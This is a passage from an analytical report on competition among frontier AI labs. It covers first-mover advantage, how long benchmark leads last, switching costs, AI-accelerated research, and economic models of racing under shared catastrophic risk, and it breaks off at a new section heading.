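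None of this evidence settles whether firms race to be first, since a race can use up the profits from leading, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. A firm may also pioneer because a small chance of dominating a market is worth the risk, as Golder and Tellis suggest.

### Google and OpenAI before ChatGPT

In late 2022 Google looked better placed than OpenAI to launch a popular chatbot. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and it had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021. It could also have offered a chatbot to the billions of people who used its search engine, Chrome browser or Android operating system.

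OpenAI had strong research too, and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. It had sold access to its GPT-3 language model since 2020, mainly to software developers, but it had far less reach among the public than Google. Yet OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022, whereas Google had only begun letting small groups of users try limited demonstrations of LaMDA that August.

Google had much more to lose than OpenAI. Search advertising brought in about $149 billion in 2021, or 58% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. A chatbot that answered questions directly could reduce searches and clicks on advertisements. Because of this replacement effect, Google's gain from a successful chatbot was what the chatbot earned minus what search lost. OpenAI had no such income to protect, so its gain was everything its chatbot earned.

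Google's reputation was also at risk, because people expect a search engine to give correct answers. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that the company was moving more cautiously because mistakes would damage its reputation more than a start-up's. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers.

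Dean was speaking after ChatGPT's success, when Google had a reason to present its slowness as prudence. But there is some evidence that Google was cautious before then. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had rejected attempts by Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas to release the Google chatbot they had worked on, because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022.

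These accounts give more direct support for reputation and safety as reasons for Google's delay than for fear of losing search revenue. The financial motive is plausible, but having a lot of revenue at risk doesn't prove that Google delayed to protect it. The case also isn't a clear example of the unilateralist's curse. Google and OpenAI could have agreed on how often a chatbot would make mistakes and still chosen differently, because each mistake would have harmed Google more.

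The case fits Riordan's result only if the stronger firm is the one with more to gain from launching, rather than the one with better technology or more users. By that measure, OpenAI may have been stronger than Google. There is little sign that Google held back to avoid a race among smaller labs, as the strong firm does in the three-firm model.

Whether OpenAI was first depends on the definition. Character.AI's chatbot was already public when ChatGPT launched, and Meta had released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. ChatGPT could count as the pioneer by the standard that Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban prefer, because it was the first to reach a very large audience. Golder and Tellis would more likely call it an early leader.

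After ChatGPT succeeded, Google could no longer protect its search business from chatbots by holding back its own, and it hurried to release one.

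## What does a frontier lab lose by releasing after its rivals?

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, about 16 weeks after ChatGPT. A lab that releases after its rivals may lose customers, and may then find it harder to raise money and hire researchers. How much it loses depends on how long its rivals stay ahead and whether the customers it loses come back. A lab seems to lose fairly little by releasing a good model a few weeks late, but it can lose a great deal by going a year without a competitive one.

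### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 led for so long partly because it was so far ahead at launch, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

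A lab can lead for longer than any of its models, because the model that takes first place is sometimes from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it to o1 in December, and OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. GPT-5 later lost first place to another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro. A customer choosing a supplier cares more about the lab's lead than the model's, so seven weeks is probably too low an estimate of how long a leading lab stays in first place.

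However, some of these leads are so small that few customers would notice them. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, while the table in Epoch's study of leads has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3.

Leads are also short when price is taken into account. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) finds that models stay among the best performers for their price for only a few months. The number of developers that have reached this price-performance frontier rose from two to eight in three years. The quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. At a steady rate, that is about 6% a month, so a lab that launches the same model four months later has to sell it for about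 a fifth less.

### What is a short lead worth?

This example uses invented numbers to compare a short lead with a long lag. A lab has 30% of the customers in a market, and each week 1% of all customers reconsider which lab to use. The lab wins 40% of those customers when it has the best model, 30% when its newest model is about as good as its rivals', 20% when it is one release behind, and 10% when it is a whole generation behind.

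| Situation | Weeks it lasts | Lab's share at the end | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 7 | 30.7% | +1.3 |
| One release behind | 3 | 29.7% | −0.6 |
| A generation behind | 52 | 21.9% | −20 |

(The last column adds up the customers gained or lost until the lab's share returns to 30%. A total of 1 equals one percentage point of the market held for a year.)

In this example, a lead is worth the same in total however often customers switch. If half as many customers reconsider each week, the lab wins half as many during its lead, but they stay twice as long on average.

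Switching costs matter more when many people are choosing a product for the first time. A lab that leads then wins a large group of new customers, who stay because leaving is a nuisance. ChatGPT had this advantage because it reached the public before people had a habit of using any chatbot, and GPT-4 then kept OpenAI ahead for most of a year. A lab that takes the lead for seven weeks in 2026 gains much less, unless it also opens up a new kind of use.

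The example also shows why being last can hurt a lab more than being first helps it. A rival usually releases something better soon after a lab takes the lead, but a lab that falls behind stays behind until it produces a better model itself, which could take a year or more.

However, a lab that is a generation behind can't catch up by skipping tests, because it has no better model to release. Fear of falling that far behind is therefore mainly a reason to spend more on research and computing power. A lab deciding whether to test a competitive model for three more weeks faces the much smaller loss in the middle row.

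That loss grows if the new model would have taken the lead. Suppose it would have been the best model for seven weeks, until a rival's next release on a fixed date. If the lab launches three weeks late, it spends three weeks one release behind and only four weeks in the lead, and its total gain falls from 1.3 to 0.2. A short delay can therefore erase most of the benefit of a short lead, although this loss is still small compared with the loss from lagging by a year.

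### When does a late model become an ordinary one?

A lab that falls far enough behind has to compete with models that anyone can download and run. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, they took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one it is catching up with.

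The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may be larger. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Another Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

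These figures give a rough limit on how late a lab can be. A lab whose new model is three weeks behind the leader still has something that open models don't offer, but if it is six months behind, customers may be able to get similar performance from several companies that host open models and compete on price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the sensation it caused in January 2025.

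The penalty for delay probably grows unevenly. It may be small for the first month or two and then rise steeply as open models catch up. Customers who need the best model would leave sooner, while those who mainly want reliable service or a familiar product might stay longer.

### What could keep customers with the first lab?

ChatGPT's growth is the best evidence for a large first-mover advantage. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, even though other labs released better models several times in between. Most people who use a chatbot for everyday questions don't follow benchmark scores, and a slightly better rival gives them little reason to switch.

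Memory may make users even less likely to leave. In April 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, so someone who moves to another chatbot has to explain their job, preferences and unfinished projects again. Choi and colleagues expect switching to become harder as personal agents learn people's habits and companies build AI systems into their work. But rivals can make switching easier, as Anthropic has done by letting users import what another chatbot remembers about them.

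Companies seem reluctant to switch too. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11% of those building products on language models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. This reluctance helps a lab that releases slightly late, because its existing customers are likely to wait for its next model. It also makes lost customers harder to win back.

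Many companies use models from several labs at once. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. These companies can use one lab's model for programming and another's for customer service, then switch either as models improve. A lab that releases late may therefore lose some of a customer's work for a few weeks without losing the customer.

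User data could in theory make an early lead permanent. A lab with more users learns more about what they want, improves its model and attracts still more users. In *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?*, Hagiu and Wright (2025) think ChatGPT probably can't count on this effect to dominate its market. They see more potential in attracting outside developers, whose applications bring in users, who bring in more developers.

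An earlier article based on their research, Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021), explains why data is often a weaker advantage than an ordinary network. Each new user of a telephone network is one more person to call, even when the network is already large. Extra data usually becomes less useful as a firm collects more. Suppose a system's error rate falls with the square root of its number of users:

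| Users of the smaller firm | Its error rate | Error rate of a rival with four times as many users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 5% |
| 100 million | 1% | 0.5% |

The larger firm has four times as much data in both rows, but its lead in accuracy shrinks from 5 percentage points to half a point. A late lab therefore needs enough users to learn from, but it may not need as many as the leader. Users' expectations about which firm others will join are also less likely to reinforce the lead, because a new user benefits from data the firm already has.

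Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. Learning across users improves the product for everyone, including future users. Learning about one user, as with a chatbot's memory, improves it only for that user, which gives them a reason to stay. This second kind may matter more for frontier labs, because a late lab can buy training data or generate it with other models, but it can't easily buy a record of what a particular user has been working on.

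Large fixed costs could also favour the leaders. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes fierce competition among the leading labs, but also economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the market. A lab pays for training once, however many customers it has, so a lab with more revenue can afford a more expensive next model. Choi and colleagues suggest that a lab with better internal models may also develop their successors faster. Either effect could make a small lead last. However, according to the summary *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra also cite a new company that reached the top after 17 months.

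### How have late entrants done?

Google still had far fewer chatbot users than OpenAI a year after launching Bard, but it later gained ground. Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, estimated that Google's chatbot, by then called Gemini, received about 5% of visits to AI chatbot sites at the end of 2024 and 18% a year later, while ChatGPT's share fell from about 87% to 68%. These figures leave out mobile apps and the AI answers in Google's search results. ChatGPT's total use was still growing, so much of Google's gain may have come from new users.

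Google said in October 2025 that Gemini had 650 million monthly users. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, a count that leaves out people who use the product less often, so its lead was more than 150 million.

Those 16 weeks account for only part of Google's deficit. Bard was also weaker than ChatGPT for much of its first year, and GPT-4 came out a week before Bard opened to the public. Google's recovery is also unusual because it could promote Gemini through its existing products, and a lab without them might never have recovered from the same start.

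Anthropic is a better test, since it had no large consumer business to help it. It released Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $6 billion at the end of 2024, according to its chief financial officer, and Anthropic said it had about $1 billion at the start of 2025. (Annualized revenue takes a recent month's sales and multiplies them by 12.)

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
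|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| August 2025 | | Over $5 billion |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | |
| February 2026 | | $14 billion |
| End of July 2026 | | Over $65 billion |

The companies or their executives gave all of these figures except the last, which Reuters attributed to a single unnamed source. Cloutier and colleagues also put Anthropic above $65 billion in August 2026. OpenAI would have had to roughly triple its revenue in seven months to match that. The two companies may count sales made through cloud providers differently, so a small gap between their figures would mean little. But within two years, Anthropic's revenue rose from about a sixth of OpenAI's to a similar level.

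Growth in the market helps to explain how Anthropic gained share when so few customers were changing supplier. Menlo Ventures' survey put Anthropic's share of companies' use of language models at 12% in 2023 and 32% in mid-2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 25%. Companies' spending on these models more than doubled over the first half of 2025, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion a year, so Anthropic could grow by winning new spending, especially on programming, without persuading many customers to leave OpenAI. Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but the revenue figures show the same trend.

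A growing market therefore makes a lead more valuable if many people choose a product while the lead lasts, but it also gives latecomers new customers to compete for afterwards. While the market keeps growing this quickly, a lab that misses one launch has a good chance of making up the loss with its next model.

Google and Anthropic both survived being late, but looking only at survivors biases accounts of latecomers, as it does studies of pioneers. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In early March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then a year old. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection's chatbot had about a million daily users, so the company had little income to pay for the next, more expensive model. The case suggests that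 a lab without a large business to fund it may not survive being a generation late.

### Was Llama 4 late or just weak?

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The Information had reported that Meta delayed them at least twice because they fell short of expectations, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Meta apparently still hadn't fixed the models' shortcomings by the time it released them. An experimental version of one model, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, but the version Meta released ranked 32nd. Meta also postponed Behemoth, a larger model it had announced at the same time.

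Menlo found that the share of companies' AI work run on open models fell from 19% to 13% in the six months to mid-2025. Llama was the most popular open model, but the survey can't show how much of the fall was due to Llama 4, since closed models were also improving.

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. It also offered some researchers very large pay packages. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old accepted about $250 million over four years. Meta spent part of this money to catch up, although a company that wanted to lead might have spent heavily even if Llama 4 had succeeded.

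Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. In Epoch's table, it was 3.3 points behind the best model available at the time and about level with OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. It trailed by less than half the average gap for open models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the Intelligence Index, ranked Meta third among the labs, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

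Meta's standing fell when it released Llama 4, a weak model, after a delay of a few months, and recovered when it released a better one, Muse Spark, after a year of preparation. If lateness were the main problem, the longer wait should have hurt Meta more. This is only one company, and it could afford to wait because its advertising business was thriving (its total revenue grew by 22% in 2025). But the case suggests that a lab gains little by rushing out a disappointing model, because it may still be penalized for being behind and will also have failed publicly.

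### Do investors and researchers punish latecomers?

Share prices give some direct evidence of what investors fear. On 8 February 2023, shares of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by almost 8%, losing about $100 billion in market value, after Reuters pointed out a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. Bard was not yet available to the public. Investors were probably reacting to a sign that Google was behind and to Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered search engine the day before, so a delay alone might not have had the same effect.

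A month later, shares in the Chinese company Baidu fell about 6% when it presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, using recorded demonstrations. They rose more than 10% the next day, after analysts tried the chatbot and reviewed it favourably. The launch date had not changed, so investors must have revised their view of the product's quality.

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% again on 7 May 2025, when an Apple executive testified that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time, which he attributed to people using AI. This was a penalty for losing customers, and it didn't last either. Alphabet's shares ended 2025 about 65% higher than they began it, probably helped by Gemini's progress and a court's decision in September not to make Google sell Chrome.

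A one-day loss of $100 billion in market value may still lead a chief executive to hurry the next launch, even if the shares are likely to recover. A lab that goes public exposes itself to this pressure, but its share price would also make it easier to measure how investors respond when a rival launches first.

Private investors have backed labs that released late or had released nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion in April 2025 without a product. Anthropic's valuation was about a fifth of OpenAI's in March 2025 ($61.5 billion against $300 billion) but more than a third by that autumn ($183 billion against $500 billion). Investors seem to have cared more about a lab's researchers and growth than about whether it released before its rivals. They can still lose patience with a lab that has neither a leading model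 nor many customers, as they did with Inflection.

Researchers don't always join the lab that released first. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in May 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of its recent hires, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures don't show why people moved. Pay, colleagues and a lab's approach to safety could matter as much as its latest model.

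Losing staff may be the most dangerous part of falling behind, because it makes the next model harder to build. Customers can return within weeks if a late model is good, but a research team that leaves may take years to replace. A lab at risk of losing its best people might therefore release a model partly to reassure them, even if the launch would bring in little extra revenue.

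## How do a frontier lab's incentives differ from an ordinary firm's?

A frontier lab suffers when it loses researchers, as any firm that depends on them does. Unusually, its product can also do some of their work, so a lab with a worse model may find it harder to build the next one. Some labs also say that a more dangerous developer would lead if they didn't. Governments care who leads, and a bad enough disaster could ruin every firm at once. All of this could make a lab more afraid of falling behind. But a lab can use a new model internally without selling it, so a reason to hurry development isn't always a reason to hurry a release.

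### How much do AI models speed up AI research?

By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

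Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is a fairer comparison than counting lines of code, but someone else sets the model's goal, and the result doesn't mean Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast.

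The models are weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

The figures for OpenAI are harder to interpret. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026), a post on an investor's blog, reports that OpenAI's researchers log 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every eight-hour shift of their own. If a workday means eight hours, a single agent running around the clock would log three a day, so the figure would measure how long the agents ran rather than how much they achieved.

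*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a common doubt about such measurements, that AI agents contribute to research but find only the easy gains. Gains may also stall when people can't keep up. Anthropic found that code review by its staff became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. As Fortune (2026) noted, the company was preparing to go public when it published its figures, so it also had a reason to impress investors.

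### Would a small lead grow by itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models help find better methods. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

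They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the increase has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, an eight-point rise, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, would about double research productivity. Productivity would have to triple over the same rise to meet the 15% threshold.

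This estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues say the feedback has been getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The same threshold determines whether a lead grows by itself. Suppose two labs have the same staff and computing power, but one has methods that are twice as efficient. To keep that two-to-one lead, the leader has to improve its methods by twice as much each month as its rival does. Its lead shrinks if its better methods and models let it improve only 1.5 times as much, and grows if they let it improve 2.3 times as much. At the 9% estimate, the lead would shrink.

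Even with strong feedback, a lab that follows the leader's path three months later with the same resources stays three months behind. If progress accelerates, however, those three months represent a growing difference in capability. The lag itself lengthens only if the leader also has more resources than its rival.

A lab gets most of this benefit from internal deployment. Anthropic's charts show internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's launch. Anthropic's researchers could use the model even though the company, according to Tom's Hardware, considered it too powerful for public release. A public release might even reduce a lab's lead, because rivals could use the model for their own research and the lab would need some of its chips to serve customers.

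Revenue also pays for the next model's chips and data, so a lab short of money has a reason to release sooner. A lab with rich investors or another profitable business has less need to hurry, and a lab that sells to a limited group of customers can earn revenue without a full public release.

Using AI in its own research therefore puts more direct pressure on a lab to deploy models internally than to release them publicly. The lab could cut short the tests it runs before its own staff start using a model, and outsiders might not notice. OpenAI said in December 2025 that self-improving AI could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

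### Better us than them

Some labs argue they have to stay at the frontier because someone worse would otherwise lead. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says an effective slowdown would probably be good, but not if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". It also says a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion Anthropic thinks is needed.

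*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* lists similar arguments from other founders. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to labs whose systems he considered misaligned, and Sam Altman has presented American leadership as a safeguard against authoritarian control of AI. The paper uses the term "saviour premium" for the extra value that such a lab sees in going first. The premium equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the lab's chance of releasing a safe system and its rival's.

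For example, suppose a system costs 10 to release, a disaster would cost the lab 100 whichever firm caused it, and only the first firm to release earns anything. If the lab thinks that it and its rival each have an 80% chance of releasing a safe system, it wants to release first if a safe system would earn it more than 12.5. If it thinks its rival's chance is only 75%, that threshold falls to 6.25. If it thinks its rival's chance is 60%, it would release first even if the system earned nothing.

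The argument is sound if the lab really is safer and its involvement doesn't make the race worse. But two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, and at most one can be right. A lab that only wants to win could make the same argument, so outsiders learn little from hearing it. And since the premium grows with the harm a disaster would do, the people most afraid of AI may be the ones most willing to race.

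A lab that is right about being safer can also lose that advantage by racing. Suppose its system would have an 80% chance of being safe if the lab took its time, and its rival's system would have a 60% chance under the same conditions. If competition leads the safer lab to release a system with a 55% chance of being safe, the public would have been better off if the rival had released first at its own pace.

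A lab with this motive cares more about which rival wins than about whether it wins. It would gain nothing by beating an equally careful lab and would be content to finish behind several such labs. It should hurry when a careless rival is close to leading. One way to test a lab's claim to this motive is to check whether it also hurries when its closest rival is careful.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do. That fits firms that fear losing more than they value winning, but it is weak evidence of such fear, because a universal pause would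 also let a lab near the front keep its place.

"Better us than them" is mainly an argument for developing capable models. A lab also has some reason to release them, because it may need customers and a public reputation to influence how others use AI. But if it skips safety tests to stay ahead, it undermines its reason for wanting to lead.

### What do governments want from the labs?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, describes how governments have become involved in the race. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership. The United States has restricted exports and investment to promote its own technology and slow competitors, and China and the European Union have started similar initiatives.

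This attention can restrict releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic was also reported that month to have placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A government may want a lab to develop models quickly but give only its own agencies access to them.

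Government support could also reduce the penalty for being last. A government that sees a lab as a national asset may give it contracts or help it get electricity and chips after a commercial failure. Inflection had no such help when it failed commercially. But a lab that depends on government contracts may fear losing its special status to a more capable rival.

Governments and labs also care about different rankings. If the best three labs are all American, the third has fallen behind its competitors but the United States still leads. National rivalry could therefore explain pressure on American labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would hurry a release because of Anthropic.

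### When losing is almost as bad as disaster

A firm normally gains when a rival's product fails, but a frontier lab would be ruined along with its rival if the rival's AI caused a disaster large enough to destroy the whole industry. One might expect this to make every lab careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) explains why it might not. In its model, each team has a given level of skill and can give up some speed to make its system safer. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would ruin everyone.

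Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and that making a system completely safe slows a team by 1 unit of speed. The leading team's skill gives it a head start of 0.2 units. If losing to a safe rival would be as bad as a disaster, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 20% before its rival would take more risk to overtake it. If losing would deprive a team of only 40% of the value of winning, the leader can choose up to 50%. In general, the leader's maximum safety level is its head start divided by the share of the value of winning that a team loses by coming second, capped at 100%.

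The fear of losing therefore makes the winner less safe, even though both teams want to avoid a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors also find that the danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's abilities. But each team in their model chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond if a rival slows down.

### When would two firms stop?

Fudenberg and Koh add time to this problem. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

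Once a firm's rival has stopped, another step is worthwhile if the percentage increase in future profits would exceed the percentage chance of destroying them. For example, a step that raises profits by 5% is worth taking at a 3% risk of ruin but not at 7%.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find upper and lower limits on how far the technology goes. In one of their examples, a firm that is level with its rival raises its profit at a rate of 0.8 as it advances, of which 0.3 comes from having better technology and 0.5 from taking a larger share of the market. The risk starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances. The two are equal when

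0.8 = 0.2e^(0.4t), which gives t = 2.5 ln 4 ≈ 3.5.

This upper limit is where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival's technology would not improve. Because the rival is in fact improving, such a firm overestimates how many customers it will gain. If even this firm would stop at 3.5, no firm has a good reason to go further as long as its rival will stop too. When each firm can immediately see what the other does, either one can stop at 3.5 knowing that the other will then do the same.

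The lower limit is the level at which a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival never gets past the starting level, would stop. As the firm pulls ahead, it has fewer customers left to take, so each further step is worth less. In the example it stops at about 1.9, by which point the chance that a disaster has happened is about 44%, compared with 78% by the upper limit. Competition can therefore add a lot of risk, but with these numbers even a monopolist would accept a lot of it.

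Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different times before it.

### What if a rival doesn't stop?

Labs can't always tell when a rival has stopped training better models. If the news takes time to arrive, a lab that stops first loses customers and remains at risk until its rival finds out. Each lab would then rather stop second, which makes this a war of attrition.

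If news that a rival has stopped arrives slowly enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, with time measured in years, disaster comes after one year of racing on average, and this equilibrium exists if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. The threshold is this high because stopping together at the start would be worth 10 years of current profits to each firm, compared with about 1.2 years for racing on. Even a 6% chance of the news arriving before the disaster therefore justifies stopping first. When news is fast, the firms still go past the upper limit, but the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

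A firm might also worry that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be willing to stop. If news takes two years on average in the same example, the results are:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
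| Above about 17% | Two willing firms become less likely to race forever as trust increases |

If each firm has a 50% chance of being willing to stop, two willing firms have at most about a 4% chance of racing forever. But there is a 75% chance that at least one firm isn't willing, and disaster is then certain. The trust thresholds are low because the example assumes that racing is very dangerous. A firm that saw less danger would need more trust before it stopped.

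Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always make a firm more likely to stop. It reduces the risk of stopping first, but it also means a firm loses less by continuing until it is sure the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for that proof, neither will stop.

The risk in this model comes from developing the technology, not from using it. A lab would add risk by training better AI systems even if it released none of them, but not by continuing to sell its current one. The model can therefore explain why labs keep developing AI that they consider dangerous, but not why they would release it early.

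### Does shared ruin cancel out?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* does consider release, and it argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on whether a firm wants to go first. The argument is easiest to see with the earlier numbers. A system costs 10 to release, has an 80% chance of being safe and would cause a disaster costing each firm 100 if it weren't. Let a safe system be worth 20 to the first firm and nothing to the second:

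- The first firm expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14.
- The second firm expects −0.2 × 100 = −20.

Both expect to lose, but the first expects to lose 6 less. If the disaster cost 1,000, they would expect −194 and −200, still a difference of 6. The disaster's cost is included in both results, so it cancels out when a firm compares them. The paper calls the range in which a firm goes first despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". Here it covers prizes between 12.5 and 37.5, and if the disaster cost 1,000, it would extend to 262.5.

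The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that if one firm holds back, its rival immediately releases a system that is just as dangerous. Suppose the rival would instead test for longer and release a system with a 90% chance of being safe. The firm that held back would then expect −10, which is better than the −14 it would get by going first. It should hold back whenever doing so would make the rival's system more than 6 percentage points safer. If the disaster cost 1,000, an improvement of more than 0.6 points would be enough. A worse disaster gives a firm more reason to hold back if its restraint makes the rival's system safer.

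Holding back can be worthwhile even if it only delays the disaster without making it less likely. A firm that discounts future losses by 10% a year should hold back when doing so would postpone its rival's release by more than about three and a half years. If the disaster would instead cause a loss of 1,000, a delay of about four months is enough.

The paper's model also assumes that more research time makes systems safer, so a rival that released later would release a safer system. The cancellation works when the rival is about to release anyway. The paper defends assuming this on the grounds that it describes a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default.

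Abraham and colleagues show what happens with and without that assumption. In their model, two countries each choose to develop artificial general intelligence at a normal pace or to accelerate. If either accelerates, both face the same expected cost from a possible disaster. With a prize of 100 for the first country and 20 for the second, an expected cost of 30, and a 70% chance that a country accelerating alone comes first, a country's payoffs are:

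| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps a normal pace | 60 | 14 |
| Country accelerates | 46 | 30 |

If its rival accelerates, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, however bad the disaster would be. If its rival keeps a normal pace, the country loses 14 by accelerating, and would lose more if the disaster were worse. In Choi and colleagues' terms, the shared disaster reduces the preemption incentive but not the fear-of-missing-out incentive.

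This result assumes that the second country adds no danger by accelerating. If its acceleration raised the expected harm from 30 to 50, it would lose 4 by joining the race, so it should keep a normal pace even if its rival accelerated. With five or six frontier labs, one more lab hurrying may add little to the danger, especially if it is well behind. The cancellation argument is therefore more convincing for a trailing lab than for the leader, because if the leader waited, all the other labs might have time to finish their tests.

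## Have labs brought releases forward because of rivals?

Most accounts of hurried releases come from employees who talk to reporters. These employees often disliked the hurry, and people rarely contact reporters about a launch that went to plan. The cases below can therefore show whether rivals have ever caused a hurried release, and sometimes what the lab feared, but not how common such releases are.

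### ChatGPT and a rumour about Anthropic

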